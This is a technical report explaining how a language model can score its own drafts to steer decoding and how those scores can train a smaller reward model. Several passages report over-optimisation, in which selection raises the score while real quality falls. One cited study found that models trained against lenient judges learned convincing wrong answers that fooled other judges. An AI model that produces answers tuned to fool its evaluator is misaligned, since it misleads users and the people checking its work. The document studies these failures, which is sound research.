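# Steering a language model with its own judgements, and training a smaller reward model to replace them

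## What the method is and the terms it uses

Steering a language model with its own judgements is a way to get better text from the model without retraining it. The model writes several possible continuations of an answer, then scores each one under a second instruction. The program running the model keeps only the highest-scoring continuation. Scoring takes a lot of computation, so a developer may later train a much smaller model to predict the scores and use its predictions instead.

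### How a language model writes

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer ends.

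Decoding means choosing tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all", and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "that" comes up about once in twelve tries. Pure sampling picks odd words too often. A common remedy is to divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, which is nearly greedy. Self-judgement needs some randomness because the model has to choose between different drafts, and greedy decoding would produce the same draft every time.

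These rules choose one token at a time by probability, but a likely sentence can still be a bad one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) distinguishes such token-level algorithms from "meta-generation", which works on partial or complete texts. A model that scores its own drafts is mostly doing meta-generation. The prefix is the part of an answer written so far. A segment is a stretch of tokens, such as a sentence or a reasoning step, that the program scores and keeps or drops as a unit. Best-of-N means writing N complete answers and returning the highest-scoring one.

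A score can also act on single tokens. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to add a weighted reward to each candidate token's log-probability. In the four-word example, with a weight of 1, "the" would tie with "all" if its reward were 0.3 higher than that of "all".

### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number rating how good the answer is. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the term more broadly to include fixed rules and models that write critiques. This report uses the narrower sense. Such a model is often a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with a small extra layer that turns the network's state at the last token into one number. Some reward models rate only finished answers. Others, which Wu calls process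 reward models, rate the intermediate steps, and steering an answer partway through requires scores of this kind.

The usual training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. For example, the prompt might ask why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A says that cold makes the starch in the crumb recrystallise faster, which makes the crumb firm. Answer B says that the fridge dries the bread out. A reader who knows the subject prefers A.

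To learn from this, developers use a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

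The training loss, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes out in full, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, a difference of 1.5. If the reader preferred A, the model's probability for the recorded choice is .82 and the loss is 0.20. If the reader had preferred B, the probability would be .18 and the loss 1.70. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, and the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is about four and a half times as large in the second case, where the model ranked the pair wrongly.

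The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A reward model fitted this way can therefore rank drafts of an answer to one question, which is all best-of-N requires, but its raw score does not indicate whether the best draft is good enough to send.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pairs as judgements, made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. It also notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Answer B above, for example, is short and confident, and many people believe it.

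### The two stages in one example

A language model can grade answers in place of people. In this practice, called LLM-as-a-judge, a developer gives the model the question, an answer and a description of what counts as good, and the model returns a score or a preference. The judge is often a different, stronger model than the one that wrote the answer. Developers can train a reward model on its judgements, which is the first step of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the method described here, the model that wrote the answer also judges it.

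In the bread example, the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer, drafts three opening sentences. The program sends each draft back to the generator with a judge prompt, an instruction that asks for a score and states the standard to apply: "Rate from 1 to 5 how accurately and clearly this text answers the question." The sentence about starch gets a 5, the one about drying out gets a 3, and a remark about the long history of bread gets a 1. These scores are self-judgements because the same model, with its weights unchanged, both wrote the text and scored it. The program keeps the starch sentence as the new prefix, has the generator draft three candidates for the second sentence, and repeats this process until the answer is complete.

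After several thousand questions, the developer has a large set of scored texts. In the second stage, the developer uses these scores to train a student reward model, a smaller model that learns to reproduce the self-judgements. The student can learn to predict the scores directly, or it can learn from pairs of texts. For example, the starch sentence scored higher than the drying-out sentence, and that comparison goes into the Bradley–Terry loss just as a human preference would. Once the student is trained, it scores the drafts that the generator writes.

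Distillation means training a small or fast model to reproduce what a larger or slower one computes. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trained GPT-2 small, a tiny model even then, on texts annotated for the desired attribute, then used it to score candidate tokens at every step of generation. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) distilled that scorer into a more efficient one and used small reward models to guide larger generators, for instance one built on TinyLlama to guide Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Self-judgement keeps this pairing of a small scorer with a large generator but changes where the scores come from. The large model can also provide more than scores. One prompt in *RM-Distiller* (2026) has it rewrite a rejected answer into a better one with as few edits as possible, which yields a pair that differs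 in little except quality.

Fidelity is how closely the student agrees with the judge it imitates. It doesn't measure whether either of them is right, so a student that perfectly copies a mistaken judge has perfect fidelity.

### What "no external labels" means

An external label is a rating, preference or correct answer that comes from a person, a test or another model. The method uses no external labels for the task at hand, so nobody has to grade the bread answers or write a reference answer first.

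People still influence the judgements, partly by writing the judge prompt, which sets the standard. The wording of that prompt can make a large difference. In an early trial reported in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same model two different judge prompts and compared its rankings with human ones. With a prompt that added a point for each of five qualities, the model agreed with people on 65.1 per cent of pairs. With a prompt that offered five descriptions of quality as a multiple choice, it agreed on only 26.6 per cent. A figure that far below half probably reflects many tied scores, which match no ranking.

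The ability to apply the standard comes from earlier training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages: predicting the next word in large amounts of text, learning to follow instructions from examples, and learning from preference pairs, which people usually label. A model that has been through the third stage has learned from many human opinions about what a good answer looks like. Training on examples of judging also helps. When Yuan and colleagues added 1,630 worked examples of grading to the training data, chosen because their scores agreed with human rankings, the model's agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent.

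Surveys of the wider field set the boundary in much the same place. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into five levels by how much people must still supply during learning. It puts language-model judges that apply human criteria on the second level, only one level above a human verdict on every answer. It treats evaluators that train themselves as a boundary case, because many still start from human examples or human-written prompts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines "self" by automation. The loop must run without ongoing human annotation, but it may include outside components such as teacher models or verifiers.

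A self-judgement also may not track the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained against judges that are not shown the correct answer, and found that these judges score plausibility. The training produced wrong answers that also convinced other judges, and a strict panel drawn from three model families accepted 55 per cent of them. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first reduced that to about 1 per cent. "The fridge dries it out" is a plausible answer of this kind, and a model that leans towards treating it as true will score it well.

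Choosing among drafts can make such errors worse. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that a decoder that only maximises reward can choose unnatural text that scores well, and its method keeps the output close to what the model would ordinarily write. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while real quality falls. It can happen without any training.

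### Self-rewarding training is something else

The term "self-rewarding" comes from Yuan and colleagues' paper and refers to a training method. They started with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers together with the 1,630 grading examples. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times, with scores out of five, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair, unless they tied. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs (3,964 in the first round of self-training and 6,942 in the second) using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to the pairs without a separate reward model. The updated model wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

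On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.94 per cent after the initial fine-tuning to 15.38 and then 20.44 per cent. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent. In the version of the paper published at the ICML conference, Yuan and colleagues added a further round, which reached 22.97 per cent. The three rounds gained 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to run out. The gains call for some caution, because answers more than doubled in average length between the first model and the third, judges are known to favour length, and mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all.

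Self-rewarding optimization uses the model's scores to change its weights, whereas steering at decoding time leaves the weights fixed. Since the same weights generate and judge the answers, each update alters both the generator and the judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured the effect of this when the judgements are poor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task and flipped some of its self-assigned labels until only 72.1 per cent agreed with GPT-5's. In one run the judge changed with the model, and in a control run the judge was frozen while the generator kept learning. The first update was identical in both runs. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When agreement was reduced to 17.0 per cent, the further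 losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later loss therefore came from the judge changing along with the generator. Steering at decoding time changes neither, so it cannot make the judge worse in this way, but a bad judge will keep making the same bad choices in every answer.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, but that the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially over further rounds. This conflicts with the collapses less than it seems to. The reward in their proof is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, without a judge prompt, and a model fails if it gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. A model could pass that test by becoming certain of a false answer.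 Zhu and colleagues checked against an outside evaluator, which is closer to what a user cares about.

### Why act at decoding time

*A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) defines its subject by the condition that the model's parameters stay frozen. Users often cannot change the parameters anyway, for example when they rent a model through a company's interface. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points to the flexibility of decoding-time methods when the weights are fixed or inaccessible. Reweighting individual tokens still requires the model's probabilities, which such an interface may not provide, but best-of-N with a judge prompt requires only text input and output.

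Steering a model with its own judgements takes extra computation on every answer, because of the drafting and scoring. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, but a developer does it once and every later answer benefits. *PITA* (2025) notes the extra computation for steering methods in general, even those that use small guidance models, and *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) notes it for large judges that must score each candidate separately. It also applies to RAIN, a 2023 method in which a frozen model evaluates its partial answers and backs up when they score badly. The extra computation may well be less than that of a training run for a few hundred answers, but probably not for millions. A student reward model is useful at that scale because, after one training run of its own, it needs little computation for each score.

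The judge's standard, however, is easier to change than the student's. If the bread answers are now for eight-year-olds, the developer adds a line to the judge prompt, and the new rule applies from the next answer on. The student learned from scores given under the old prompt, so it generally needs new scores and another round of training to follow the new one.

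## How to get a score from a model about its own text

A judge prompt has to state the standard and get a reply that a program can turn into a number. The program can read the score from the model's written answer, so that a reply of "4" counts as 4. Most of the formats below also use the probabilities of the other tokens, which show how close the model came to a different verdict.

### Multiple-choice questions

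Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, had a model solve problems one reasoning step at a time. After each step they gave the same model a different prompt, which contained worked examples of evaluation and asked whether the new step was correct, with A as the option for "correct". The score is the probability of that letter:

C(step) = P("A" | judge prompt, question, steps so far).

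If the model assigns a probability of .72 to "A", .24 to "B" and .04 to everything else, the step scores .72. An alternative step might score .55. A program that read only the letters would treat both steps as correct and could not rank them. Each score takes one call, in which the model generates one token.

A model may also tend to choose one letter regardless of what it stands for, which is called label bias. If the bias adds the same amount to the logit of "A" for every step, all the scores rise but the ranking of the steps stays the same. The bias causes errors when the program compares the score with a fixed threshold, or when it reads only the letter, since a strong bias then makes every verdict an "A".

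The method RAIN reads only the letter, so it needs a correction. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, asked the model whether its own text was harmless or harmful and counted the verdicts as +1 and −1. They then asked again with the two options swapped and took the average:

s = ½ (verdict with "harmless" as A + verdict with "harmless" as B).

Suppose the model answers A both times. A means "harmless" in the first order and "harmful" in the second, so the average is 0 and the bias toward A cancels out. This method requires a second call for every text. Many drafts will also tie, because the score can only be −1, 0 or +1. A program with access to the probabilities could instead score each order as P(harmless) − P(harmful). If the probabilities are .9 and .1 in one order and .6 and .4 in the other, the two scores are .8 and .2, and their average is .5.

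### Ratings as expected values

Drafts of an answer to the same question tend to differ by degree. A rating from 1 to 10 captures these differences better than a choice between two options, but it is often still too coarse. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALMA* that several answers may all get a 9, which leaves no way to tell which is best.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the whole distribution over the ten scores. They normalised the ten probabilities so that they added up to one, and computed the expected value:

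s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10).

If a model gives one draft a probability of .5 for a score of 7, .4 for 8 and .1 for 9, the expected rating is 7.6. If it gives a second draft .3 for 6, .6 for 7 and .1 for 8, the expected rating is 6.8. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a program that used only the written digit would rate them equally. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the expected rating to lie between −1 and 1, which turns 7.6 into 0.47 and 6.8 into 0.29. This takes no extra calls to the model, but the program needs access to the probabilities. Some models write 10 as two tokens, the first of which is also the token for a score of 1, and a scale that ends at 9 avoids this ambiguity.

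Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected value with the most likely verdict across four judges, several formats and two sets of human preferences. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain most of the difference. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores of two answers tied in 17 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 35 per cent with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the expected value picked the better answer 72 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 69 per cent with Llama. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied in 20 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 24 per cent with Llama.

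How much the correction adds depends on the judge. On the RewardBench test, Wang and colleagues measured a rise from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, while Yasunaga and colleagues report a gain of 17 points for a small Llama 3 judge of their own. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat the single written score, and that the best scoring range varied with the judge and the dataset.

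Even a rating of a single text can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, which takes ten calls per text for a five-point scale. This is probably unnecessary for ranking drafts, since every draft is scored with the same list and a constant shift doesn't change the ranking. It matters more when the absolute score is used, for instance to decide whether a text passes a threshold.

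### Comparisons in both orders

The model can also read two drafts side by side and name the better one. Lee and colleagues took the logits of the tokens "1" and "2" and applied a softmax to get a probability for each draft. They did this twice, with the drafts in opposite orders, and averaged:

P(X beats Y) = ½ [P("1" | X shown first) + P("2" | Y shown first)].

Suppose the model gives X a probability of 0.8 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second, for an average of 0.6. Lee and colleagues kept such results as soft labels, here [0.6, 0.4], because recording only that X won would hide how narrow the win was.

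The averaging removes position bias, the tendency to favour a draft because of where it appears. Suppose the model's real preference for X is d logits and the bonus for coming first is b logits. X then wins with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second. The average of the two is above one half exactly when d is above zero, however large b is. But if the program reads only the written verdicts, it loses the preference whenever b is larger than |d|, because each draft then wins once and the result is a tie.

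Wang and colleagues observed this loss with Llama-3.1-8B. When they took a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts, the judge was right on 56.7 per cent of RewardBench pairs, with ties counting as half right. When they used the same two calls but averaged the probabilities of the two orders before taking a verdict, it was right on 73.1 per cent.

Newer models still have position bias, but the amount varies widely between them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins for the first position differed from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69 per cent of the time. The bias also depends on the task, so a developer can't look up a model's bias once and subtract it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest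 bias of 0.041 in that test, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position in both orders in 795 cases, and in 794 of them it chose the second.

Self-judgement makes the problem worse because the drafts come from one model and resemble each other, so d is small and even a modest b can decide the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on sets of six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on easier sets from six models of very different strength. Judges were about three times as inconsistent when the answers were close, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts,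 depending on the judge, when the prompt did not allow a tie, so the second call is hard to do without.

### Reasoning first, and asking more than once

In all these formats, the model gives its verdict immediately. It can also reason first. Lee and colleagues first asked the model to explain which of two texts was better, then appended the explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. Comparing two texts in both orders then takes four calls, two of which generate a whole paragraph.

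Whether reasoning helps a judge seems to depend mostly on the format of the verdict. Lee and colleagues tested comparisons and found that reasoning consistently brought the verdicts closer to human preferences. Wang and colleagues found that judges that gave numerical scores did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, but that reasoning helped most judges when they only had to name the better of two texts. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent on one test when it had to name the winner without reasoning.

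Wang and colleagues think reasoning makes ratings worse because it reduces their spread. Once the model has written a judgement such as "this answer is vague", it puts nearly all the probability on one score. With GPT-4o, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of the ratings from .103 to .039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected value is then almost the same as the written digit, so it no longer captures slight preferences. However, they tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, and none of their judge models was specially trained for long reasoning.

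Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which can run with reasoning on or off, so they could compare the same model as a judge with and without reasoning. Reasoning clearly helped in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check steps. It did little for safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the verdicts worse, in some cases because the model brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning used many more tokens on all of these tasks.

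The model can also write criteria for the question before it judges. This takes less compute than writing an explanation for each comparison, because the same criteria can be used for every draft of an answer. Feng and colleagues found that a model with such criteria changed its verdict 16.1 per cent less often when the order of the two answers was swapped. They think a judge without explicit criteria applies a slightly different standard to each pair.

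Averaging several verdicts, as Yuan and colleagues did, is the other way to spend more calls. For a rating without reasoning it is mostly a waste. Five sampled ratings of the first draft above would typically miss its expected value by about 0.3, and a single look at the probabilities gives 7.6 exactly. Sampling is worth more when the model reasons first, because each explanation leads to its own distribution. The program then averages over m explanations:

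s = (1/m) · [s(explanation 1) + … + s(explanation m)],

where each term is an expected rating. Three explanations that lead to 7.9, 6.1 and 7.6 give 7.2. Yasunaga and colleagues decided against reasoning in their judge partly because of this expense.

Repeating the same comparison only removes chance variation. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found two judges close to this pattern, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were over 95 per cent reliable from one run to the next but whose position bias exceeded 0.10. If the budget allows two calls, the second should swap the order of the answers.

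### Scores that come without a question

A program can also compute a score without asking the model for an opinion. The most direct one is the log-probability of the text, which adds up the model's log-probabilities for each token:

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(token t | x, earlier tokens).

Length distorts this sum. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of .5, scores −2.77. An answer of eight tokens, each with a probability of .6, scores lower, at −4.09, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.51, which reverses the order. The computation needs no judge prompt and only one pass over the text, or no extra pass if the program saved the probabilities while the model was writing.

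Log-probability measures how expected a text is, so the common claim that the fridge dries bread out may well score higher than the correct explanation. The same model might still rate the correct explanation higher when a prompt asks about accuracy, since the question directs it to what it knows about starch. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that using such measures of confidence as training rewards makes already likely texts even more likely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested one such measure, self-certainty, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform spread. Training on it collapsed for a small general model on science questions, and after about 200 steps even for a model that specialised in mathematics. Using these measures to choose among drafts also favours likely texts, though it doesn't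 change the model's weights.

Two refinements make the measure more specific. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) averages the probabilities of only the tokens in the final answer, so a two-token answer with .9 and .7 scores .8. This outperformed the other rewards in the paper's tests, but it needs a task with a short final answer, which an explanation of stale bread doesn't have. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares how surprising an answer is when it follows the question with how surprising it is alone. A stock phrase that would fit anywhere gets a low score because the question makes it only slightly less surprising.

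Other methods compare two probabilities of the same text, which removes much of what makes a text likely in general. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, use two prompts, one that tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines and one that permits anything. The score of an answer is

log π(answer | positive prompt) − log π(answer | negative prompt).

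If answer X has log-probabilities of −20 and −23 under the two prompts, its score is the difference, 3. If answer Y has −18 and −19, it scores 1, so X wins although Y is more likely under both prompts. This method takes two passes over each text, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. On Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it was more accurate than asking for a verdict, but that may be more because small models of 2023 answered judge prompts badly than because this score is a good measure.

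*Alignment-Aware Decoding* compares two models instead: a model trained with DPO and its reference model, the version from before that training. It may seem odd that the aligned model's own probability won't do, since the training was supposed to make good answers likely. The reason lies in the form of the ideal result of such training. For two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂,

log [π_aligned(y₁) / π_aligned(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂) / β,

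where β sets how closely the aligned model must stay to the reference. Let y₁ be better by 0.2, with β = 0.1, so that the last term is +2. If the reference model favoured y₂ by 3, the sum is −1, and the aligned model still finds the worse answer more likely. Subtracting the reference model's term leaves +2 and puts the better answer first.

The method applies this to single tokens, scoring each candidate by log(π_aligned / π_ref) and picking the highest. For example, a token with a probability of .30 in the aligned model and .10 in the reference scores 1.10, while one with .50 and .60 scores −0.18. The method picks the first, whereas greedy decoding would pick the second. But a nonsense token that rose from .00001 in the reference to .0002 in the aligned model would score 3.0 and beat both, so the method first discards every token whose probability in the aligned model is below a set fraction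 of the highest. If that fraction is one tenth, the cutoff here is .05.

In tests with four models and six preference datasets, this gave the highest average reward in all 24 combinations, ahead of greedy decoding and best-of-2. A separate reward model scored the outputs, so the results show agreement with learned preferences and may not fully reflect what readers prefer. The log-ratio is also less of a self-judgement than it seems, because it recovers what the preference data taught the model, including the annotators' biases. A developer cannot change the standard by editing a prompt. Computing the log-ratio requires the weights of both models and a pass through each for every token.

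SelfRW (2026) contrasts two pruned versions of one model, which are copies with some of the weights removed, so it needs no separately trained reference. The contrast can only measure what one copy has kept and the other has lost. Whether that difference reflects quality depends on the pruning, and the method uses no stated standard of quality.

### Why an unfinished answer is harder to score

A prefix has no settled quality of its own. Li and colleagues define its value as the average score of the texts that begin with it. The value of "Robbing is", in their example, is the average of the scores for "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". In general,

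V(prefix) = average of s(prefix + continuation) over the continuations that the generator would write.

Suppose the generator completes the prefix "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge because" with the correct explanation 60 per cent of the time, for a rating of 5, and otherwise writes that the fridge dries the bread out, for a rating of 2. The value of the prefix is the average rating, 3.8. That number can't be read from the prefix alone, so a judge that scores the prefix directly has to forecast what the generator will write next. A judge that is asked only about accuracy has not been asked for that forecast.

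The right forecast also depends on how the program will continue the text. If it will draft three continuations and keep the best, the chance that at least one is correct rises to about 94 per cent, and the value of the prefix rises to 4.8. A prefix that usually leads to mediocre text but occasionally to something excellent then has a higher value than the average of its continuations.

One remedy is to write some continuations and score those, so that the model doesn't have to predict how the text will end, but this requires generating much more text. RAIN combines the two approaches. It first scores the unfinished text directly, then corrects the value of each prefix as the search scores longer texts that begin with it. Another remedy is to ask only about what has already been written. Xie and colleagues asked whether the latest step was correct given the earlier ones, which the model can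 judge without knowing the ending. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly looks for the first wrong step in a solution, although it trains extra parts of the model to do so. Such questions suit mathematics, where a wrong step usually invalidates everything after it, but they don't detect correct steps that fail to lead to a solution.

### Choosing a format

Whether to rate drafts singly or compare them depends on the number of drafts and the strength of the judge. Rating eight drafts takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 and a knockout contest takes 14. Comparisons can also form a cycle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which ratings cannot. With ratings, the program can also set a threshold and start again if no draft reaches it. Wang and colleagues recommend comparisons for large judges such as GPT-4o and single ratings for small ones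 such as Llama-3.1-8B, in both cases without reasoning. For large judges they also suggest ranking the whole list in a single call. This was accurate with GPT-4o, but it had the worst position bias of the list formats they tried.

The advice against reasoning predates the studies of models trained to reason, and it no longer looks right for mathematics and code. For tone, clarity or harmlessness, an expected rating without reasoning is sensible to try first, because it needs only one call and one token. A developer still has to test how often the scores are correct on the task itself.

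Whether to score whole answers or segments depends on how soon a mistake can be detected. A wrong line in a calculation can be detected immediately, and dropping it early avoids generating the rest. The quality of a story or an argument may depend on its last paragraph, so it is safer to score finished drafts. If the program scores segments, it should cut them at the ends of sentences or steps. Otherwise one candidate may stop in the middle of a clause, and the judge may give it a lower score for that alone.

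## How to tell whether the model's judgement is worth using

Choosing among this generator's drafts improves the answer only if the judge favours the better ones more often than chance. For example, a judge that can only tell a sound explanation from gibberish doesn't help if the generator never writes gibberish.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit as the average quality of the drafts after selection minus the average before. Let u be the true quality of a draft and w the weight that the program gives it, for example 1 if it keeps the draft and 0 if it drops it. Then

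gain = E[w·u] / E[w] − E[u] = Cov(w, u) / E[w],

where E is the average over the generator's drafts. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when better drafts tend to get higher weights. It is zero if the scores have nothing to do with quality. It is also zero if all the drafts are equally good, as they are under greedy decoding, and then even a perfect judge gains nothing.

When the judge only accepts or rejects, three numbers settle the matter. Let p be the share of drafts that are good, t the rate at which good drafts pass and f the rate at which bad ones pass. By Bayes' rule,

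P(good given accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Subtracting p gives the gain, p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f), which is positive exactly when t is larger than f. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing t with f. If 90 per cent of drafts are good, a judge that accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time but produces no gain.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this difference "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, and they tested whether it predicts real results. They paired each of 12 models as a writer with each of the 12 as a judge, and had the writer try again until the judge accepted an answer. The prediction fitted much better with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

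### What RAIN's accuracy figures predict

Li and colleagues measured how often the models they used with RAIN correctly judged whether an answer was harmful, taking GPT-4's verdict as the truth. They also had three of the models write 500 answers to each question and pick the one they judged best.

| Model | Accuracy of self-judgement | Harmless answers, one sample | Harmless answers, favourite of 500 |
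|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 60% | – | – |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 84% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 98% | – | – |

These are models of 2023, and the smallest judged little better than a coin toss. Picking a favourite gained them almost nothing, as the formula says it should. The 30B model is the interesting case. If it was right 81 per cent of the time on harmless and harmful drafts alike, then t = 0.81 and f = 0.19. With p = 0.822,

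P(harmless given accepted) = 0.666 / (0.666 + 0.034) ≈ 0.95.

The top choice out of 500 was harmless only 88.1 per cent of the time, so at least one assumption behind the 95 per cent figure must be wrong.

The assumption of equal error rates is the easiest to doubt, because Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If the accuracy test used drafts in the same proportions, a judge that always answered "harmless" would have scored 82 per cent. A judge that accepted 90 per cent of harmless drafts (t = 0.90) and 61 per cent of harmful ones (f = 0.61) would have scored 81 per cent. With those values the formula gives 87 per cent, close to the actual result, so an overly lenient judge could explain the shortfall.

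Another assumption is that errors are independent, so that every draft has the same chance of being good and of being misjudged. In practice, some questions are much harder. Suppose that a tenth of the questions almost always drew a harmful answer and the rest drew a harmless one 91 per cent of the time. The average is still 82 per cent harmless, but with the original t and f the filter now reaches only about 88 per cent. More samples hardly help on the hard questions. When one draft in a hundred is harmless, an accepted draft is harmless only 4 per cent of the time, because the judge wrongly accepts more harmful drafts than there are harmless ones. RAIN's search did better with the same model and judge, at 97 per cent, possibly because it steers towards better drafts instead of only filtering them.

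The large number of samples may also have helped less than it seems. RAIN's score can only be −1, 0 or +1. If Li and colleagues used that score to pick the best draft, hundreds would have tied for first, and the winner would have been no better than any other accepted draft.

Finally, the judge and the evaluator may apply different standards. GPT-4 decided what counted as harmless, and people gave similar ratings where Li and colleagues compared them. For ordinary LLaMA-2 13B answers, people rated 89.5 per cent harmless and GPT-4 rated 91.1 per cent harmless. But the 30B model may have understood "harmful" differently from both. Such a disagreement affects the same kinds of text every time, so stronger selection increasingly favours the texts that the judge rates higher than the evaluator does, which is one cause of over-optimisation.

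### Where checking is easier than writing

Self-judgement rests on the hope that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Song and colleagues call the gain defined above the generation-verification gap. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same term for a different quantity, the share of questions with at least one correct draft minus the share for which the program picks a correct one. If 90 questions in 100 have a correct draft and the program picks one for 75, this gap is 15 points. A wide gap is good in Song and colleagues' sense, because selection helps, but bad in the other, because the program is failing to pick correct drafts it already has. The rest of this section uses Song and colleagues' sense.

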